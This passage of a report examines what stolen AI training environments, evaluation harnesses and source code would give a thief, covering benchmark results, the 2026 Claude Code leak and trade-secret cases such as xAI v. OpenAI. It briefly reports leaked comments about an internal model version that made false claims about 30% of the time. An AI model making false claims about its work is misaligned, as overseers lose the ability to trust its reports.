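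Earlier experiments support this. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on the same benchmark. But Mercor wrote both the training tasks and the benchmark, so a thief would probably see smaller gains on work less like the training tasks.

Open projects provide better evidence on transfer. Earlier open datasets mostly targeted a single benchmark, whereas *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* used over 100 ablations to find data that helps with many kinds of task. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples, and the resulting model averaged 44.8% across seven benchmarks, 3.9 percentage points more than the strongest alternative. The experiments showed that the choice and diversity of task sources mattered. A thief who took environments for only one product might therefore train a model that is good at little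 else.

Together AI released 258,000 recorded attempts at 51,000 coding tasks from 1,655 repositories. After training on this data, Qwen3-32B solved 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The score warrants caution because OpenAI argues in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that contamination has made the benchmark unreliable.

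In both open projects, the model learned by imitating examples rather than by reinforcement learning. Together AI's examples came from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model, so some of the improvement probably came from that model's skill. A thief could copy this approach by running a strong model through stolen environments and training on its successful attempts, which would not require a large reinforcement learning system. One vendor founder told Barber and Denain that developers who are behind tend to prefer imitation for this reason.

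Evidence from commercial models is weaker. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis believes environments from Surge AI played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Nobody has published a comparison with versions of the models trained without those environments.

### How long a set of tasks stays useful

A developer might discard a task once its model passes about 70% of the time, according to Barber and Denain. Frontier models can reach that level in months. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though copied answers probably account for some of the rise.

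Progress on APEX-Agents was also fast. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (February 2026) reported a top score of 26.6% on its corporate law tasks. On a later Mercor leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% overall. The two figures cover different tasks and grader versions, so the real improvement may be somewhat larger or smaller.

A task set that no longer improves its owner's model much may still be useful to a thief with a weaker model. When Mercor published its training experiment in September, Qwen3.5-397B started at 16%. A week later, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on the revised benchmark. Qwen could still have learned a lot from tasks that were too easy to teach Claude much.

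ChinaTalk gives another reason for the value to fall. As strong models become widely available, a developer can use one to produce example solutions, or even write new environments, instead of buying them. The copied applications may stay useful longer than the tasks, since one simulated spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks and a thief could write harder ones for it. Coding environments more often contain a single task each, so they would lose their value sooner.

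### One model, two scores

A developer who changes the training data or the reward needs an evaluation harness to find out whether the change helped. If the harness measures the wrong thing, the developer may keep harmful changes and discard useful ones.

Tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, show how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of one model in two harnesses in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations (compaction).

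| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the adapter. A developer with only the Standard results might have spent months improving the model's reasoning, when better memory would have helped more. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

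OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier. Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised the score to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features, so the official harness tested the model under unfamiliar conditions.

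ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The makers of another harness, Strands Agents, claim a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, but ARC Prize has not verified this. The model scored 30.16% in the Standard harness.

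### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro

A harness can also give misleading results because its tasks are faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended months before. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one, running tests and inspecting failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task.

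The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details that the prompt did not mention, such as a particular implementation, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice as often as the agents did. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

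Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. It may have benefited from tests that checked too little, or memorized the original code. Two versions of a model could therefore differ by several points without differing in programming ability.

A company's internal harness would preserve the results of such audits as a list of tasks to skip and tests to correct. Someone who copied the harness would avoid repeating the engineers' 1,430 individual reviews. The copied settings might help less, because OpenAI saw its gain from retained reasoning in models it had trained to use that reasoning.

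## What leaked source code let others build

Competitors can read leaked source code, so past leaks give a rough idea of what a thief could do with a copy. Windows code leaked in 2004 and 2020, the code of the video-streaming site Twitch in 2021, and that of the Russian search company Yandex in 2023. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. None of these leaks included software for training a frontier model, but the Claude Code leak exposed a leading developer's agent harness.

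### What came out and what was missing

| Leak | What came out | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and NT 4.0 (2004) | About 13.5 million lines of Windows 2000, and parts of NT 4.0 | Most of the system |
| Windows XP and Server 2003 (2020) | A 43-gigabyte archive that also held older Microsoft systems | XP's login program and many drivers |
| Twitch (2021) | Nearly all the site's code, with its change history | Viewers, streamers and staff |
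| Yandex (2023) | 44.7 gigabytes of code for search and other services | Change history, most trained models, the search data |
| Claude Code (2026) | About 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files | The Claude models and the servers that run them |

Estimates of how much of Windows 2000 leaked vary widely. Mook, in *Microsoft investigates leak of Windows source code*, gave a rumoured size of 35 to 50 million lines for the whole system, which would put the leaked part at 27% to 39%. Pinsent Masons' *Don't mess with our code, warns Microsoft* cites reports of at most 15%. Microsoft said the leaked code was too little to build a working copy. The leak seems to have come through a partner, as with the training data vendor Mercor. eWEEK's *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (2004) reported that the files came from a computer at Mainsoft. Mainsoft had licensed the Windows source since 1994,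 according to Cherry's *Source Code Leak Raises Issues* (2004).

An outside developer known as NTDEV got much further with the 2020 leak, compiling much of Windows XP within about a week. In Windows Central's *Windows XP leaked code compiled into working OS to prove authenticity*, NTDEV said that the kernel was easy to compile and that the resulting programs seemed identical to the retail versions. The leak lacked XP's login program, so nobody could install XP from these files. The Server 2003 code was more complete, and G5 Cyber Security's *Windows XP and Server 2003 compiled from leaked source code* reports that NTDEV installed it in a virtual machine. One person had rebuilt a 17-year-old operating system without Microsoft's help. This fits Naur's expectation that programs would keep running after their authors had gone. The experiment did not test whether NTDEV could improve the operating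 system.

### How Claude Code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a compressed program that runs on the user's computer, so outsiders could study it before the leak. Some had reverse-engineered it by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). An early version had also exposed its source in February 2025. The following month, the code-hosting site GitHub acted on an Anthropic takedown notice against a network of 15 repositories (GitHub, 2025).

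The 2026 leak came from a source map, a debugging file that links a compressed program to the files its programmers wrote. TechSpot (2026) reports that version 2.1.88 included a 59.8-megabyte source map from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. This gave reverse engineers, who usually have to guess what a compressed function is for, the programmers' own file structure and comments, along with features Anthropic had not released.

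Anthropic confirmed the leak to Nolan (*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026) and blamed human error in packaging the release. It said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan also reported that the leak did not include the model's weights.

Anthropic then asked GitHub to remove the copies. GitHub disabled a network of over 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had claimed that most of them infringed its copyright to the same extent, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic later narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies, as APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports. By then, Anthropic could no longer contain the code. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

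### Looking for security flaws

Leaked code can help attackers for decades because companies keep using old code in new products. *Microsoft Goes After Source Code Downloaders* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2004) reports that soon after the 2004 Windows leak, someone claimed to have built an attack from the files, but Microsoft disputed the claim. In 2020, the security company Sophos acknowledged that commented source code makes serious flaws easier to find, but expected the Windows XP leak to be mostly harmless.

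An audit in May 2026 suggests that leaked source code can remain a security risk for many years. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025* (Twinkle, 2026) is an AI agent's account of searching the Windows 2000 files leaked in 2004 for its owner, a security researcher. The agent reported 45 possible flaws and was fairly confident of 11. Four matched flaws that Microsoft had fixed between 6 and 25 years after releasing the system. All four were public by the time of the audit, so prior knowledge may have helped the agent find them, and nobody has independently checked the results.

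Twinkle also describes a stronger case, in which a researcher who had read a different leaked version of the Windows kernel found two flaws that Microsoft patched in 2016. Attackers exploited one of them.

Source code also contains clues that the finished program lacks. One of the four flaws was in a network service, where a programmer's comment from March 1998 recorded the removal of a check on the length of incoming data. In another case, the agent could not determine how much an attacker could control because a file was missing. Researchers had found that flaw in 2013 by testing the running program.

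Security analysts who searched Twitch's code reported finding thousands of passwords, access keys and other credentials. These are often the most urgent problem after a leak, but a company can replace them within days, while a weakness in the design takes longer to fix. After the Claude Code leak, a security researcher told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help skilled attackers get round its safeguards.

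### Learning designs and plans

The Claude Code leak revealed much about how Anthropic handles long tasks. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness keeps a short index always loaded and fetches detailed notes only when it needs them. The agent treats these notes as hints and checks them against the current code before acting. When a conversation gets too long, the harness first trims old tool outputs, then summarises the recent session, and finally compresses the whole conversation and reloads recently used files.

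A competent engineer could build a version of this from the description above. RAND's workshop participants made a similar point about insights small enough to leak in a phone call. The leaked code adds exact limits, such as 5,000 tokens for each reloaded file, and shows how to handle awkward cases. These details would save some testing.

The files also contained plans and the results of experiments. *Anthropic Goes Open Source* (2026) counted 44 switches for features at various stages, about 20 of which Anthropic had built but not yet released. One feature would let the agent keep working in the background while its user was away. Comments described an internal model version that made false claims around 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Competitors rarely see such a result, though they could not determine its cause from the comments alone.

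Another part of the code put fake tool definitions into the program's traffic when there were signs someone was recording Claude's answers to train a competing model. A competitor who knew about this defence could try to filter out the fakes. Anthropic would then have to change the defence, so this part of the leak probably lost value quickly.

The Yandex leak was also useful mainly as something to read. Search-ranking specialists studied a list of 1,922 factors that the search engine could use to order results, though Yandex had marked nearly two-thirds of them as outdated or unused. The specialists wanted to move their clients' pages up the rankings, which didn't require building a search engine. Twitch's files revealed individual streamers' earnings and plans for an online game shop.

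### The ports of Claude Code

Shrivastava, in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, reports that Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, rebuilt the core of Claude Code in Python within hours of the leak, using an AI tool called oh-my-codex. He published the result as claw-code. *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), an early description of the project, claims that within two hours it received 50,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. It also announced a version in another programming language, Rust. That version became the main program, and Rust makes up 96% of the code in UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*.

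Stars measure attention better than use. An early Rust version of the port reportedly had about 20,000 lines, or 4% of the leaked total. It could edit files and run commands, but it sent its requests to Anthropic's models, so its users still paid Anthropic for the most expensive part. Jin's project showed that an individual could quickly reproduce the core of a harness from its source.

A small harness may still be good enough for some work. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues compared the source code of eleven harnesses, including the leaked one. One of them, Mini-SWE-Agent, runs its agent with about 100 lines of code. Its developers reported that it solved over 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 72.7% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code. The models and test conditions differed, so the higher score does not mean that Mini-SWE-Agent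 is better. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in large harnesses deals with safety, the user interface and extensions, which such benchmarks do not measure.

### Did rival products change?

Barbaste and colleagues also compared the April and July 2026 versions of eight harnesses and found that several rivals had become more like Claude Code. The right-hand column below is an inference from how such programs work.

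| Change in rival harnesses | How engineers could have learned it without the leak |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI copied the names of Claude Code's hooks, the points where users can run their own scripts | Users need the names to write the scripts |
| Codex CLI added a tool for importing Claude Code's sessions and settings | The files are on users' computers |
| OpenHands, an open-source harness, adopted Claude Code's plugin format | Plugin writers need the format |
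| OpenHands separated fixed from changing instructions in the same way, which saves repeated computing | Users can record the requests that the program sends |
| Two more harnesses began loading tool descriptions only when needed | The requests also reveal this |

These changes show that rivals copied Claude Code, but not that their engineers read the leaked files. The comparison has no baseline from before the leak, because its first versions date from April. If the leak helped, it was most likely with the designs in the last two rows, since an internal design is much clearer from source code than from recorded traffic. Even there, it may only have saved rivals some investigation.

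Rivals also had good legal alternatives to the leaked code. OpenAI and Google had already published the source code of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that Qwen Code, from the Chinese company Alibaba, began as a copy of Google's program. Chinese developers published detailed analyses of the Claude Code leak. But in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, Stan (2026) expected Chinese rivals to benefit that July because of a warning from Beijing that Claude Code was a security risk, not because of the leak. No public evidence links a rival's commercial success in 2026 to the leaked code.

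The leaked copy also became outdated quickly. By July, Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206, and OpenAI had expanded Codex from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million in three months. A company that built its product on the March files would have had to keep up with such changes on its own.

### A leaked game that volunteers kept developing

Leaked code has occasionally led to a lasting product. MicroProse released the combat flight simulator *Falcon 4.0* in 1998 and then closed the studio that made it. The source code leaked in 2000, and volunteers used it to repair and extend the game. One group's version, *Falcon BMS*, was still receiving major updates in the 2020s.

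Several conditions made this easier than competing with Anthropic or Microsoft. The game's owner had stopped developing it, and *Falcon BMS* requires players to buy the original game, which supplies what the source code lacked. The volunteers wanted to play the result and could spend years learning how the program worked. Their success is another exception to the strict version of Naur's theory.

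### Why competitors hold back

An established company risks a lawsuit if it uses leaked code. In 2004 Microsoft warned that it was illegal to post, download or use the leaked Windows source code, and sent letters to people who had downloaded it. Copyright can cover a close rewrite as well as an exact copy, but it does not protect a general method, so a competitor may read about a memory design and write its own version.

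Trade secret law can protect methods only while they remain secret. The law firm Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* explains that widespread disclosure can end this protection even if a company gets many copies removed. It adds that US copyright generally does not cover material generated entirely by AI, though it may cover a person's selection and editing. If Claude wrote parts of Claude Code without enough human contribution, Anthropic might have trouble claiming copyright in those parts.

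Companies that want to imitate a product with less legal risk often use a clean room. One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to reproduce the basic start-up software of IBM's personal computer. The method gives a company evidence that any similarities came from the product's function and not from copying its code.

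Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux, generally refuses contributions from people who have seen Windows source code. ReactOS, a free operating system compatible with Windows, restricted contributions in 2006 and audited its code after a developer alleged that some of it came from disassembled Windows programs. A leak is more likely to hurt these projects than help them, because a volunteer who reads the files out of curiosity may no longer be able to contribute.

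Claw-code's supporters also described it as a clean-room rewrite. Jin finished the first version in hours, which left little time to document a strict separation between reading the original code and writing the new code. An AI tool could do the two jobs in separate sessions, but a court would probably still ask what the second session had received.

Other competitors would gain little even if the code were free. A company that copied all of Twitch's software would still need to attract streamers and viewers. When the rival site Kick launched in late 2022, it rented streaming technology from Amazon, Twitch's owner, and competed for streamers by offering them 95% of their subscription income.

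### What would restrain a state or a secret user

| Restraint | Ordinary competitor | State or secret user |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and lost reputation | Strong | Weak while the use stays hidden, or if local courts do not act |
| Clean-room rules | Strong for projects that depend on a clean record | None, unless the user plans to publish the product |
| Lack of customers | Strong for a site like Twitch | Weak if the user wants the software for itself |
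| Missing weights, data, chips or skilled staff | Strong | Strong, unless it can get them elsewhere |
| Ageing of the copy | Strong in fast-moving fields | Strong, unless it keeps access to new versions |

When legal restraints are weak, people can quickly build on leaked code. The source of Zeus, a program for stealing bank details, leaked in 2011, and other criminals soon used it to build and sell a successor called Citadel. They didn't need a famous brand or a clean record, and the leaked program already did most of what their customers wanted. A state agency that searched leaked code for security flaws would be in a similar position, since it could use any it found without telling anyone.

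An AI developer that secretly used stolen training software would be especially hard to catch. Harnesses and operating systems run on customers' computers, so investigators can search them for copied names or unusual pieces of code. But the developer can keep its training software on its own servers and release only the model, or only the model's answers. A better data filter or a steadier reinforcement learning program might improve that model without leaving any trace of the stolen code in it.

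The lack of known products is therefore much better evidence against public clones than against secret use. Many people had the Windows and Claude Code source, and any large commercial copy would have attracted attention, yet no major competitor is known to have emerged from either leak. A thief who took a private training codebase would also have an advantage that readers of a public leak lacked, because his competitors would not have the same files.

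## Code taken by departing engineers in autonomous driving and AI

An engineer who copies private code before joining a rival brings files that no other competitor has, and usually understands them. Companies have sued several such engineers since 2017, first in self-driving cars and more recently in AI. Much of what the public knows comes from complaints, which give only one side's claims. Some engineers admitted copying files, but courts rarely decided whether a rival had used them.

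### Acquiring a secret and using it

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue anyone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses its trade secrets. The *Complaint* (2025) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed against its former engineer Xuechen Li quotes the Act's definitions. Acquiring a secret counts if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, such as theft or breaking a duty of secrecy. An engineer who copies code to a personal account against his employer's rules can therefore be liable even if he never opens the files again.

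The engineer's new employer may have done nothing wrong. To win against it, the owner must show that the company itself acquired or used the secret, or is legally responsible for what the engineer did. All the cases below went to federal courts in northern California, where this is particularly hard to prove. Some other states accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court assume that an engineer in a similar new job will rely on his old employer's secrets. California rejects it because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor. Its courts have also held that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation.

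In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeal court distinguished possessing source code from using it. Intel had run a supplier's compiled program that, according to Silvaco, contained Silvaco's stolen code. The court held that running the program was not using the source code, just as eating a pie is not using the recipe. By the same reasoning, people who use an AI model would probably not be using the stolen code that trained it, although its developer would be.

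### Waymo and Uber

Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, resigned in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought later that year. Google's project became Waymo, which sued Uber in February 2017. Waymo alleged that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) from a design server six weeks before he left. The files were mainly hardware designs rather than code, and included circuit boards for lidar, a sensor that maps a car's surroundings with laser pulses. An internal email that came out during the lawsuit described the server's contents as low-value.

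In May 2017, Judge William Alsup ruled on what Uber could do until the trial. He provisionally found that Uber had known or should have known that Levandowski had the files, and that at least some information from them had probably reached Uber's lidar work. He barred Levandowski from that work, and Uber fired him the same month. The companies settled in February 2018, after less than a week of trial, so no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Waymo received about 0.34% of Uber's shares, then worth some $245 million. Uber promised not to use Waymo's confidential information, but its chief executive said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached the company.

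The best evidence about software came later, when Uber disclosed in its November 2019 quarterly report that an independent expert had reviewed its self-driving software and made adverse findings about some functions. Uber warned that it might have to pay for a licence or redesign those functions. It did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much code was involved or whether it came from files or from people's memories.

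In March 2020, Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one file as a trade secret. The file was a weekly progress report that listed the project's goals and unsolved technical problems but contained no runnable code. He and the prosecutors put the loss at up to $1.5 million. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, and has offered rides in Waymo's cars through its app since 2023. Whatever it gained from Waymo did not give it a lasting self-driving business. That failure is poor evidence about what the files were worth, because one of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian in 2018 and the lawsuit had led to the loss of the engineer it had paid so much to hire.

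### Tesla, Apple and Xpeng

Tesla's suit against Guangzhi Cao was more clearly about source code. Cao worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, until January 2019, when he left for the American arm of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Tesla alleged that he had copied more than 300,000 files and directories. Cao admitted uploading Autopilot source code to his personal iCloud account but denied stealing it. Tesla demanded documents from Xpeng but did not sue it, and Xpeng denied any wrongdoing.

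Cao and Tesla settled in April 2021. Cao apologised and paid an undisclosed sum, and no court decided whether Xpeng had received the code. Xpeng did well afterwards, and in 2023 Volkswagen agreed to invest about $700 million in it and develop cars with it. But Xpeng had a large engineering staff and had hired many other people from competitors, so we can infer little about Tesla's files from its success.

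Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, had also planned to join Xpeng. He told Apple in April 2018 that he was leaving, and the FBI arrested him at San Jose airport that July. He had transferred files to his wife's laptop and taken circuit boards and a server from an Apple laboratory. The charge concerned a 25-page document with schematics for a circuit board. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 and was sentenced in 2024 to about four months in prison. Prosecutors did not accuse Xpeng of wrongdoing.

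Prosecutors charged two more engineers from Apple's car project. In January 2019, they accused Jizhong Chen of taking photographs in a secure workspace and keeping more than 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics. In an indictment unsealed in 2023, they accused Weibao Wang of taking software source code before he left to join the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. Wang flew to China in 2018, hours after agents searched his home, and has not been tried.

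The criminal cases were unlikely to reveal much about how anyone used the files. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that someone took a secret intending to benefit someone other than its owner and knowing that this would harm the owner, but not that anybody used it. The Google engineer Linwei Ding could therefore be convicted of theft although the judge found that he had built no product. Even Apple, which owned the files and employed the engineers who wrote them, did not turn them into a car, and it reportedly cancelled its car project in February 2024.

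### WeRide's inference from ten weeks

WeRide, a self-driving company with operations in China and California, came closest to persuading a court that a rival had used its source code. It alleged that its former chief executive and Kun Huang, its former head of hardware, had taken part in a scheme to build a competitor, AllRide, with WeRide's code. WeRide could not compare the two companies' programs before the court ordered AllRide to disclose its own.

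*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by Sarah Tishler for the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes the evidence WeRide offered against AllRide. AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide. WeRide's expert said that no company could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the car's roof, as WeRide did, although most competitors used the bumper or the rear-view mirror. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position.

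In 2019 the judge found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction, which restricts a defendant until trial. It is suggestive, but the expert worked for WeRide, and a demonstration may need far less software than a commercial service. AllRide could also have copied the radar's position by looking at one of WeRide's cars.

In April 2020 the court ruled against the defendants without a trial because they had destroyed evidence, including emails. WeRide therefore never had to prove how much of its code AllRide had used. AllRide never became a major competitor, and WeRide listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2024.

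### What xAI alleged against Xuechen Li

xAI hired Li in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped to develop and train its model, Grok, and was responsible for components across the company's technology. According to the complaint, he sold about $7 million of shares in the summer of 2025 and received the last of the money on 25 July. The same day, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

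xAI noticed the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs. It says that Li met its lawyers twice that week with his own lawyer present, admitted taking the files, and admitted that he had renamed and compressed them and deleted logs to hide it. He also gave xAI a handwritten statement. These would be important admissions, but the public account of them comes from xAI, and Li has not made them in a guilty plea. xAI further alleged that he changed the password of the most important account on the day it confronted him, then claimed not to remember it.

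The complaint describes the files only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features superior to ChatGPT's, and does not list them. Beck Reed Riden's summary of a later complaint says that xAI accused Li of uploading all of Grok's source code to personal iCloud and GitHub accounts, and listed training and fine-tuning processes among its secrets. If that is true, Li took far more of what an AI developer needs than Ding did. As far as the charges show, Ding's documents described systems but did not contain their code.

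On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at a competitor, or discussing it with a competitor's staff, until xAI had confirmed that its files were gone. The judge found enough evidence to justify an emergency order, which is well short of a finding that he was liable.

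OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never started work there. Li said in court filings that the day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room, seized phones and computers, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. The restraining order therefore let him object to parts that might force him to incriminate himself. No charge or conviction appears in public accounts of the investigation. xAI's claims against Li are in a separate lawsuit, so its loss to OpenAI did not decide them.

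### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) describes its central claim, that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to gain access to its secrets. xAI alleged that OpenAI had targeted Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, for their access to its source code. Fraiture had allegedly copied code for xAI's infrastructure and inference cluster to a personal device, then joined an OpenAI team working on similar technology. OpenAI replied that he had deleted any such material before he joined.

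Judge Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left around the same time. xAI had cited encrypted messages with one OpenAI recruiter and downloads by its engineers while they were negotiating job offers. But it had not alleged that OpenAI had received the files, put them into its systems or made anyone's job conditional on handing them over.

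One claim in xAI's earlier filings looked stronger. According to Beck Reed Riden's summary, Li opened his personal accounts from OpenAI's network, and OpenAI learned of this while he was starting his job. That account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it withdrew the offer and Li never joined, which the judge also assumed. By keeping Li out of OpenAI, xAI had weakened its own case, since OpenAI could hardly use his files through work he never did there.

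xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused in March, on the ground that a company must investigate before it sues. xAI's next version relied on a single event, a presentation that Li gave to OpenAI engineers while they were recruiting him. He had allegedly disclosed reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques for Grok 4. The suit had begun with source code and ended with methods that someone could explain on slides.

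Lin dismissed this version on 15 June. Her reasons, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, concerned what OpenAI knew and what it did. xAI claimed that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential". For OpenAI to know that it was hearing trade secrets, its engineers would have had to understand that "confidential" referred to xAI's information and not to the recruitment process, and that the material was a trade secret and not just sensitive. xAI had offered no facts to rule out the innocent explanations.

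Even if Li had disclosed secrets, OpenAI had only listened, and Lin held that a company acquires a secret only by actively seeking it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that she considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring. Otherwise, employers might risk a lawsuit whenever they asked about someone's previous work.

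A US judge dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI with prejudice, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so xAI cannot bring the same claims again in that court. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1.04 million of OpenAI's legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith.

The ruling does not establish that OpenAI received nothing from xAI. At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in a complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin never examined OpenAI's code or decided whether Li's slides contained secrets.

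Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, is an example of a stronger complaint, though it concerns hardware secrets and its claims are so far only allegations. Apple says that a former engineer used a flaw in its login system to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also says that OpenAI's hardware chief, also a former Apple employee, asked job candidates to bring actual parts to interviews. Beck Reed Riden contrasts this active collecting with the passive receipt alleged in xAI's complaint. Apple also alleges that OpenAI used its secrets by having a supplier apply Apple's metal-finishing technique after misleading the supplier about whether Apple had given permission.

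### Why use of training code is hard to prove

In older software cases, the product could reveal the copying. Autodesk, which makes design software, sued a Chinese rival whose program had the same oddities and bugs as its own. A judge let that claim proceed in 2015 because the rival could have introduced those bugs only by copying large parts of Autodesk's code.

Training software gives outsiders no such clues, because it stays on the developer's servers. If a deduplication setting improved a model, outsiders could not tell from the model's answers whether the setting was stolen or the developer had found it by experiment.

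Tishler also argues that proof is difficult because even developers cannot fully explain how their models work. This matters more if a court has to decide whether stolen code gave a model a particular ability than if it only has to decide whether the developer used the code. Investigators could look for evidence of use by comparing the two codebases and reading change histories, access logs and messages, without understanding the model's weights. The main obstacle is getting access to those records, because the code's owner has to describe the misuse plausibly before a court will order disclosure, and most of the facts it needs are in the rival's systems.

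The kinds of evidence that helped WeRide may not work as well against an AI developer. WeRide's code needed a radar in a particular place, which anyone could see on the car. Training code may need a particular network or kind of chip, but these are hidden inside a data centre. Fast development is also weaker evidence of theft, because AI developers constantly release new abilities and learn from one another's publications. About two months after DeepSeek announced its result, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a recipe that outperformed DeepSeek's, without stealing anything. If a plaintiff argued that ten weeks was impossibly fast, the defence might cite such examples to the jury.

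Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for unexpected jumps in ability, or for patent applications that closely match the stolen material. Both could help an owner reach disclosure. But a careful thief would not patent a stolen training method, and many unexpected jumps have legitimate causes.

### What the files did for the competitors

| Case | What the engineer took | Public evidence of use by a rival | The rival afterwards |
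|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo v. Uber | About 14,000 files, mainly hardware designs | A provisional finding on lidar, and an expert's undisclosed findings on software | Gave up its self-driving unit |
| Tesla v. Cao | Autopilot source code (copying admitted) | None | Xpeng grew |
| Apple's engineer Zhang | Circuit schematics and equipment (admitted) | None | Xpeng grew |
| WeRide v. Huang | Source code (alleged) | A fast demonstration and the radar's position | AllRide did not become a major competitor |
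| xAI v. OpenAI | Source code and post-training methods (alleged) | None | OpenAI remained a leading developer |

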